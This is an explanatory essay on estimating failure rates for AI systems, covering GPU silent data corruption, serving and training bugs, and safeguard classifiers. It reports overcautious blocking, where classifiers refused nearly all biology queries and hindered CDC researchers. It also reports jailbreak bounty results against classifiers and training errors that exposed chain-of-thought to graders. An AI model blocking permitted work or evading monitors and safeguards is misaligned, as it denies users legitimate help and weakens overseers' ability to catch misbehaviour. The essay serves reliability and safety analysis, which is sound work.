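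One of the quick checks is a checksum. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a GPU multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. You can also get these totals without the full product by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying A by those sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had written 23 instead of 22, the first row of its product would add up to 42 instead of 41, which would reveal the error. For large matrices, calculating the totals from the sums takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication.

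The method is old, but it had been nearly useless for language models because training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, and rounding alone makes the two totals disagree. AEGIS takes its sums from 32-bit registers inside the chip, before the final rounding. In tests with injected errors, this version caught nearly all errors as large as its typical rounding noise. The version that summed the rounded results could do this only for errors about 10,000 times larger.

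The other quick check uses work that GPUs already do twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. The two results should be identical to the last bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each, and a mismatch confirms an error without further work. When a checksum suggests an error, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, and reports an incident only if the results differ. ByteDance ran the checksums on a sample of operations, which kept the total slowdown to 0.86%.

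AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. The fingerprints detected 12 of them, and the checksums and related warnings detected the other 6. Only 3 incidents showed up as training failures, such as a loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) that was no longer a valid number. Without the detector, the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed.

Lei and colleagues then ran the chip vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines with a history of silent errors. The tests detected two of the eight, while AEGIS detected all of them. The AEGIS result is weaker evidence if AEGIS was also used to select the machines, as seems likely. Another published estimate puts the recall of such vendor tests at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate in their test to ByteDance's screening of every GPU before use, which had already removed the easily detected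 faults.

Screening misses many faults because they can be rare and can depend on the data. Researchers trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings and got a wrong result once. At that rate, an engineer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. When the researchers scaled the inputs of the faulty multiplication up or down, errors appeared only in certain ranges. Another GPU flipped one bit of a stored value without triggering ECC, so even protected memory can corrupt data silently.

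### A rate for silent corruption

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is a rate of about 5 per 10 million GPU-hours, or 510 FIT, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 8 per 10 million. For Llama 3, six interruptions in 21.2 million GPU-hours is a rate of about 3 per 10 million, with an interval of 1 to 6. The table lists these with the other chip figures, all calculated from the published counts using the formula for a Poisson interval.

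| Event | Count | GPU-hours (millions) | FIT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory error, Delta A100s | 34 | 9.6 | 3,500 | 2,400–4,900 |
| Uncorrectable memory error, Delta H100s | 24 | 2.1 | 11,300 | 7,200–16,800 |
| GPU replaced, Delta A100s | 4 | 9.6 | 420 | 110–1,100 |
| Any interruption, Llama 3 | 419 | 21.2 | 19,700 | 17,900–21,700 |
| SDC interruption, Llama 3 | 6 | 21.2 | 280 | 100–620 |
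| SDC incident, ByteDance | 18 | 35 | 510 | 300–810 |
| GPU with at least one SDC incident, ByteDance | 13 | 35 | 370 | 200–640 |

At 510 FIT, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have a silent error about every eight days. Google estimated a similar interval, one to two weeks, while training its Gemini models, but the error rate per chip can't be calculated from that interval without knowing how many chips were running.

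The agreement between ByteDance and Meta is also weaker than it appears. Meta counted interruptions, so someone noticed all six of its events. If Meta noticed them mainly because training went visibly wrong, the comparable ByteDance figure is the three visible failures, or about 1 per 10 million GPU-hours. Meta's rate would then be about three times as high, and its true number of silent errors could be well above six. With counts this small, the difference might also be due to chance.

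**Stability.** AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second. If the halves had equal GPU-hours and the rate was constant, a split at least that lopsided towards the first half would happen by chance about 5% of the time. That is only moderate evidence of a decline, but there is good reason to expect one because ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as it found them.

The repeats are much stronger evidence against a single shared rate. Eighteen incidents struck 13 GPUs, so five were repeats. If 18 incidents were scattered at random over 10,000 identical chips, roughly the size of ByteDance's larger jobs, the chance that even one chip would be hit twice would be about 1.5%, and five repeats would be almost impossible. Every incident that AEGIS detected was also reproducible on the GPU where it happened, after gaps of seconds to days. One GPU passed all its tests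 after a reboot, then failed again a month later with the same memory fault.

A few defective chips in the fleet therefore give wrong results every few seconds or days, while the rest may never do so. The average of one incident per 220 chip-years isn't the failure rate of either group. It depends on how many defective chips got past the factory and screening tests, and on how quickly operators remove them. A new cluster with a fresh batch of chips would probably start closer to ByteDance's first-half rate of about 7 incidents per 10 million GPU-hours than to its second-half rate of 3.

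Removing defective chips one by one will not eliminate silent data corruption if new defects appear as chips age. Nor has anyone shown that healthy chips never make errors. AEGIS detected no one-off errors on healthy hardware, so by the rule of three their rate should be below 3 per 35 million device-hours, or 86 FIT. This limit applies only to the operations AEGIS was checking at the time.

ByteDance looked for errors that AEGIS had missed by replaying whole training tasks and investigating unexplained failures. It found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a calculation outside the part of the model that AEGIS monitors. Four silent errors thus caused visible trouble, and AEGIS caught three of them. This gives an estimated sensitivity of 75%, but with only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

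Both of AEGIS's methods depend at some point on two computations giving different results. If the repeat runs on the same GPU, as it appears to, a chip that makes the same mistake every time would produce matching results and go undetected. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they saw was intermittent. This may be partly due to how they looked for faults, though screening before use would also have removed chips with consistent faults.

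False alarms and unconfirmed warnings also make the count less certain. AEGIS gave 21 warnings that did not meet its standard for a confirmed error. Eleven came from GPUs whose faults the engineers could reproduce, but six came from a single GPU that looked suspicious for a month and passed every test. AEGIS also once flagged a bug in the training software. So 510 FIT is the rate at which one detector, watching most of the work on pre-screened GPUs, confirmed an error. It is still a far better input to a fault tree than a guess, since a factor of two or three either way would cover most of these doubts, and the reactor engineers accepted wider ranges.

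### Testing a fleet in service

A defective chip that computes wrongly without an alarm is like a standby pump that has broken unnoticed, and operators deal with both by testing at intervals. Meta uses three tools to find such chips. Fleetscanner tests machines when they are out of service for maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting a few milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for patterns in software crashes that point to one faulty processor core, without running any tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

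The pump formula gives a rough estimate of how many defective chips go undetected between tests. If new defects appear at ByteDance's rate of 370 FIT and a perfect test runs every 60 days, each defect goes unnoticed for 30 days on average. In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, about four chips would then be defective and undetected at any time. If each test catches only a quarter of the defective chips, as the vendor's diagnostics did at ByteDance, a defect lasts seven times as long and the number rises to about 31. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine one company's defect rate with another's test schedule. They suggest that improving the tests would help much more than running already perfect tests more often.

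When invalid numbers spread through a cluster during training, Meta's engineers can also rerun a few steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they isolate the one responsible. This works only if the error happens again, and with an intermittent fault it may not. Meta describes a more resource-intensive alternative, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps and the job halts if the results differ.

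### What corruption does to a model in training

Silent errors matter only if they change something people care about. Tyagi and colleagues, from Nvidia and two universities, ran the largest experiment on whether they do. They simulated the H100's design in detail, forced individual points in it to stick at 0 or 1, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then took the patterns that got past the chip's protections and replayed them during real training of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in versions with 124 million and 355 million weights.

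The study covered 7,664 training runs, each with one faulty GPU out of 16. In some runs the fault struck one step in a thousand, and in others every step. Each finished model was scored by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Runs without faults scored 28.54 and varied by up to 1%, so any larger change counted as damage.

Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of the runs finished undamaged. Faults that struck at most one step in a hundred had no visible effect on perplexity. Damage began when faults struck about one step in twenty. With one 16-bit format and a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, which is practically normal, but one run in twenty had a perplexity of 192 or worse. Those runs finished without crashing, so nothing obvious would have warned an operator.

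The number format changed how the smaller model failed:

| Format | Crashed | Finished with damage |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit, high precision) | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 (16-bit, wide range) | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

An operator would probably prefer the bottom row, since engineers can restart a crashed run. The location of the fault mattered even more. Training passes data forward through the network, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. Errors in the final adjustments did little harm, partly because the software averages the adjustments across all the GPUs. Errors in the forward pass, or in the signals sent backward between layers, occur before any averaging, and about 60% of runs with these errors crashed under the same conditions.

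Some of the damage also did not show up in perplexity. The researchers gave the larger models two language tests, one on filling gaps in children's books and one on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose perplexity had stayed near normal still scored lower than the fault-free ones. Their weights had drifted steadily away from those of an uncorrupted run, but this drift was not visible in the training loss.

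Multiplying the share of damaged runs by the 510 FIT does not give a rate of damaged models, because Tyagi and colleagues chose fault frequencies to cover a wide range, and nobody knows how common each one is in a real fleet. Some of ByteDance's faults recurred only after days. In a run with ten-second steps, a fault that strikes once a day hits about one step in 8,600, which is well inside the range that did no harm to GPT-2. But ByteDance reports a silent error in a job of about 10,000 GPUs that caused sharp spikes in the loss and the size of the weight adjustments. The spikes disappeared when engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training. Results from small models may therefore not apply to larger ones.

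Tyagi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which ran up to 4,500 training steps on 30 physically faulty machines. Using real faults avoids the question of whether simulated ones are realistic, but the study covers only the defects those machines had, and slow damage may not appear in so few steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) instead injected errors at chosen bit positions, operations and stages of training, and found that an error that starts in one place can seriously corrupt the whole process.

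None of the measurements here concern safety. Tyagi and colleagues tested how well models predicted text, filled gaps and resolved pronouns, but not whether corruption made them more likely to give dangerous instructions. GPT-2 would have been unsuitable for that test because its developers never trained it to refuse such requests. The experiment still needed would corrupt the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse, and then count the model's refusals.

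Silent errors can also occur while a finished model is answering users. Meta warns that corruption at this stage can bypass privacy and integrity policies, because corrupted values are not bound by the limits that software sets. The mechanism is plausible, particularly for a safeguard that depends on a single score, but Meta gives no figure for how often it happens. Of the five conditions for a useful failure rate, chips come closest to meeting the first three, and screening and replacement make the fourth manageable. For the fifth, the link to harm, measurements so far only connect crashes to lost computing time and silent errors to somewhat worse language models.

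## Faults in the software that trains and serves models

A fault in the software that trains or serves a model is present on every machine running the same version, whereas a faulty chip can corrupt only the work that passes through it, and replacing the chip removes the fault. Some software faults crash the job, and operators can count these as easily as chip failures. Such faults probably caused some of the Llama 3 interruptions that Meta did not attribute to hardware. Other software faults let the job continue but change what the model does.

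### Three serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three faults of the quieter kind that overlapped in August 2025 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and offers it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

A routing error sent some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Those servers had been set up for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). The error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the way the system spreads requests over servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to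 go to the same wrong server, so some users got more bad answers than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Another fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured the TPU servers and a speed optimisation started giving high probabilities to tokens that rarely belong in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change.

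The third fault was older and harder to find. The TPU servers calculate token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token would drop out of consideration. Anthropic's engineers noticed the symptom in December 2024 and wrote a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server handles together). Engineers confirmed the bug on the Haiku 3.5 model and undid the change there on 4 September. They did the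 same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching problems.

This last bug looked random to users, and for a while to the engineers. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. Littlewood's argument covers this well enough, because the fault is fixed and the conditions that trigger it arrive unpredictably. But one of the requirements he and Ladkin set for estimating a failure rate from past use is that the output depends only on the current input. This bug broke that requirement because the output could also depend on how many other requests were in the batch.

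### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only late in the month. It fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and the fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. The garbled output lasted eight days. Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

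A small routing fault is hard to detect from the overall rate of poor answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers normally judge 5% of answers poor, but judge half of the answers to misrouted requests poor. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.36%, and reviewers would have to grade about 15,000 answers before that rise was twice the size of the chance variation. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 12.2%, and about 40 answers would be enough.

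Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. These tests should catch errors like the routing one, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar run of complaints followed in March 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product built around the model. The API was unaffected this time.

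On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause, which they fixed on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them, and the company withdrew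 the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic did not report what share of requests any of the three affected. It is also unclear how many of them were faults. The deletion bug clearly was one. Lowering the default worked as the engineers intended, but people preferred the old setting. The short-messages instruction falls somewhere in between, so a count of failures for that spring could be one, two or three, depending on who counts.

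### Faults in training

A fault in training software can change a model's weights, and undoing the code change won't repair them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a classic case at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways people liked. People compared continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training adjusted the language model to earn a high predicted score, called the reward. A programmer tidying the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations that people liked least.

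A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language. As a result, the model wrote fluently while seeking the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it finished. They suggested letting the people who rate the text halt a run, just as any Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

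That model was obviously broken, but a more recent fault is harder to notice. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the reasoning as well as the answer, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Developers who want to rely on the chain of thought therefore try to keep it away from the graders, the programs and models that award the reward.

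In *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards. The error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have had some effect on its ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. Anthropic judged that this and other errors in its processes posed no significant risk at the model's level of ability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

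Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) Redwood, an AI safety group, argues that reading exactly what the graders received in 100 randomly chosen episodes would probably have exposed the error. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is about 1 in 4,000. If a fault affects only one episode in 10,000, the rule of three implies that an auditor would have to read about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it. For rarer faults, Redwood proposes an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

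Redwood admits to speculating about what happened inside the company. It thinks Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason.

### Affected share and the rate of new bugs

Once engineers know about a bug, they can usually use their logs to work out how many requests or training episodes it affected.

| Fault | When it was present | Share affected |
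|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Garbled output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure given |
| Wrong token selection | Late August to 12 September 2025 | No figure given |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | No figure given |
| Reasoning visible to graders | Training of at least three models | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |

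If traffic was steady and the misrouted share stayed between 0.8% and 16% after 29 August, the logs also imply a rough average of 0.8% to 3.8% over the whole 30 days. Multiplying this average by the chance that a misrouted request got a bad answer because of the misrouting would give the probability of failure on demand that the bug added. Anthropic did not publish that chance and would have to grade a sample of misrouted answers to find it.

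Even a perfect figure would describe a bug that no longer exists. A fault tree for next year needs estimates of how often new bugs will arrive and how much each will affect. The arrival rate can't be calculated because the exposure, here the number of changes made to the software, is missing. Three serving bugs surfaced in August 2025, which would mean that 3% of changes caused trouble if engineers made 100 changes to the serving software that month, or 0.1% if they made 3,000.

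Outsiders can calculate a failure rate only per unit of calendar time. Anthropic's two accounts describe six damaging changes in the nine months from August 2025 to April 2026, or one every six weeks, with a 95% interval from about one every four months to one every three weeks. This rough rate covers only the problems that users noticed and the company chose to write up, and it would change if engineers began shipping changes twice as often.

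It can be hard to say when a bug began. The token-selection fault could date from the day somebody wrote the faulty routine, the day Anthropic adopted it, or the day engineers removed the workaround. The load-balancing change of 29 August, which was not itself a bug, multiplied the effect of one by up to 20.

### Bug counts per release

A developer could supply the missing exposure from its own records by treating each change to the software as a demand and dividing the number of harmful changes by the total. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes in a year and traced 12 cases of degraded output to them. The estimate would be 1.2% per change, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%, which is narrower than many of the ranges the reactor engineers worked with. I see no objection in principle, and a company that releases changes gradually, as Anthropic does by trying them on a small group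 first, already has most of the records.

The records would need to be better than an ordinary bug tracker, though. They would have to list harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and set in advance how bad an effect must be to count, to avoid later disputes over cases like the lowered default. They would also have to allow for undiscovered bugs. The grader error persisted through the training of at least three models, so a count made after the first would have missed it.

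Engineers can estimate the number of missed bugs if two groups search separately. If code reviewers find 20 bugs, user complaints lead to 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The lists contain 25 different bugs, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the bugs that users notice are also the ones reviewers find easily, which seems likely. Engineers can also plant known faults and see how many the checks catch. Anthropic did something like this for the monitor that watches its training runs for reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the known hacks Anthropic tried. Anthropic has no such figure for its separate process of checking tasks before training, but it knows that some faulty tasks got through.

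The share of requests each bug affects matters as much as the number of bugs. A hundred bugs that each affect one request in a million do less damage than a single bug that affects 16% of requests, and a year's records may not include any of the most widespread bugs.

A rate per change is also unlikely to stay constant, so last year's figure could be too high or too low. When Anthropic had two of its models review the code that contained the Claude Code deletion bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not, so a new reviewing model may mean that fewer bugs reach users. But Redwood Research expects more errors to slip in as developers hand more of the work to AI systems.

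### One fault in every copy

Software faults can affect far more requests than chip faults. Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips, so one defective chip can spoil any answer its group produces. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips in groups of 50, that chip could affect one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. The routing error affected 16% in its worst hour, 320 times as large a share, and a mistake in code that every server runs could affect all requests.

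Serving a model on different chips and platforms limits the spread of faults to some extent. The garbled output and the token-selection bug affected TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service, but not customers on Amazon's and Google's platforms. A fault that enters the weights during training, however, is in every copy of the model, whatever chips it runs on. Spare servers do not protect against it because they hold the same weights.

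The serving bugs have a documented link only to worse answers, and the evidence on chips goes about as far. The training errors are closer to a safety problem. OpenAI's reversed sign trained a model towards the output that people had marked as unacceptable, and the grader error may have weakened one of the ways developers would notice a model misbehaving. Nobody has shown that either error led to serious harm. A fault tree for an AI accident would include errors like these under the branch where oversight fails, but there is no measured rate for them.

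## Input and output classifiers

A safeguard classifier exists to prevent accidents, unlike chips and serving software, which can only contribute to them, so a classifier's miss has an obvious place in a fault tree. A miss can have serious consequences. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. The company released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers added.

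### From score to block

A classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its score at every token, so the system can stop the answer partway through if the score crosses the threshold. Both classifiers are language models. Anthropic trained them on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what Anthropic's models may help with (high-school chemistry, say) and what they may not (scaling up production of restricted chemicals).

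A classifier can fail by letting something harmful through (a miss) or by blocking something harmless (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold for blocking gives fewer misses and more false alarms. Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, even a small false-alarm rate means blocking many harmless requests. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will block 9 or 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones.

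Developers therefore tend to limit false alarms first. Sharma and colleagues capped them at 0.5% or 5% on each of three sets of harmless prompts, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead weights the errors of classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request 10 times as much as a miss, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on an innocent question about security. Other weights would give the same classifier a different threshold and miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

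### Probes and cascades

Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second language model could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is a much cheaper classifier that uses the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score.

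A probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's team trained its probes on scores averaged over 16 tokens, since otherwise a single odd token could trigger a block.

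A cascade combines a classifier that needs little compute with one that needs more. In the DeepMind version, the first classifier is a probe with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave fewer errors than using either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. In Anthropic's version, everything above the probe's threshold goes to a second stage, which takes a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score.

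The first stage of Anthropic's cascade, a probe, can tolerate many false alarms because its alarms lead only to a second check. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of them, or 0.05% of all exchanges. The whole system raises a false alarm only if both stages do, which a fault tree represents as an AND gate. Misses combine through an OR gate, because a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the second stage misses 3% of the rest, the cascade misses 4.9%.

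Large developers already use such systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's system also has two stages, and that the first picks out high-risk topics such as biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic runs a probe on every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes on the requests that the probe flags. The DeepMind work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users, but Kramár and colleagues publish only test results and give no refusal rate for the deployed probes. The detailed figures from live traffic come from Anthropic.

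### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten questions to work on. From usage logs and the participants' own accounts, Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

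The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product. One report at first seemed to succeed, but only because an error in the deployment software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A fault tree would have to list that error separately from a miss, since the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

An improved version refused far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

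Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

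### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed serious weaknesses in the 2025 design. Anthropic replaced the separate input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, then added the cascade and finally the probe. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version with eight questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one method got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions. In 1,736 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one such vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak.

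The 95% intervals below come from the published counts, with the formula used earlier for pumps and chips.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
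| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The rates fall steadily down the column, and the final system costs much less to run than the others, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with any confidence. If the first and last had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the last about 15% of the time. Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about 5% of the time, so the exchange classifier probably helped. The comparison is also loose because Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between tests, and the systems guarded different models.

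### Counting false alarms

False alarms are easy to count because every request to a live service is a demand, the service logs it, and the sample is real traffic. Anthropic ran the final system for a month from 1 December 2025 on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally processes live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. At one million harmless exchanges a day, that rate would produce 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 at the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system.

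The figure of 500 flags a day is much firmer than the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals. That increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the classifiers accounted for about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic found the increase statistically insignificant. A month at a million exchanges a day would produce about 15,500 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within 2%. A few of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% slightly overestimates the false alarm rate.

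Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. The table suggests a smaller one. In the 2026 comparison the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system refused about a third less, and slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade did. Much of the 87% may therefore come from a different threshold or a different way of measuring. (The older figure is an increase per conversation, and the newer one a share of queries.)

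With this much data, the main concern about a false-alarm rate is that it may change, partly because it depends on what people ask. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues selected, their preferred probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of innocent questions about security. The same system might therefore stop a security engineer several times a week and never refuse a novelist.

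Policy also affects how often classifiers trigger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. In those cases Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer instead. At a million sessions a day, that could be nearly 50,000 sessions. Anthropic later explained that it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how fallbacks to the weaker model made it hard for independent testers to evaluate Fable 5. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5, at least for cybersecurity.

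False alarms can also do harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The false-alarm rate therefore belongs in a fault tree for a slow public-health response. It matters only indirectly in a fault tree for a weapon attack, because a company that gets too many complaints will be tempted to raise the threshold.

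### Why misses are harder to count

It's easy to measure the share of attacks a classifier misses on a fixed test set, and the 4.4% is a valid miss rate for Anthropic's 10,000 synthetic prompts. But the rate can change a lot from one test set to another. At the same threshold, the DeepMind probe with the 0.7% false-alarm rate missed 2.4% of one set of attacks, 8.6% of another and 42.5% of a third. An older type of probe missed 14% of one set and 99% of another. Results also vary with the question the attacker asks. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, four reports contained a half-detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

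To average such figures with Littlewood's formula, a developer needs an operational profile, but attackers choose which harmful inputs a classifier receives. They look for weak points and then use them repeatedly, whereas the inputs a temperature controller gets from a boiler don't depend on where the controller is weak. Once someone has found a reliable jailbreak, the chance that the classifier misses their next harmful request is close to 1, regardless of last month's average.

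The rate of 0.005 per thousand therefore measures how often paid testers found a serious hole when searching for one, not the chance that a harmful request gets through. The 198,000 attempts were also not independent demands, since each tester presumably built on earlier attempts.

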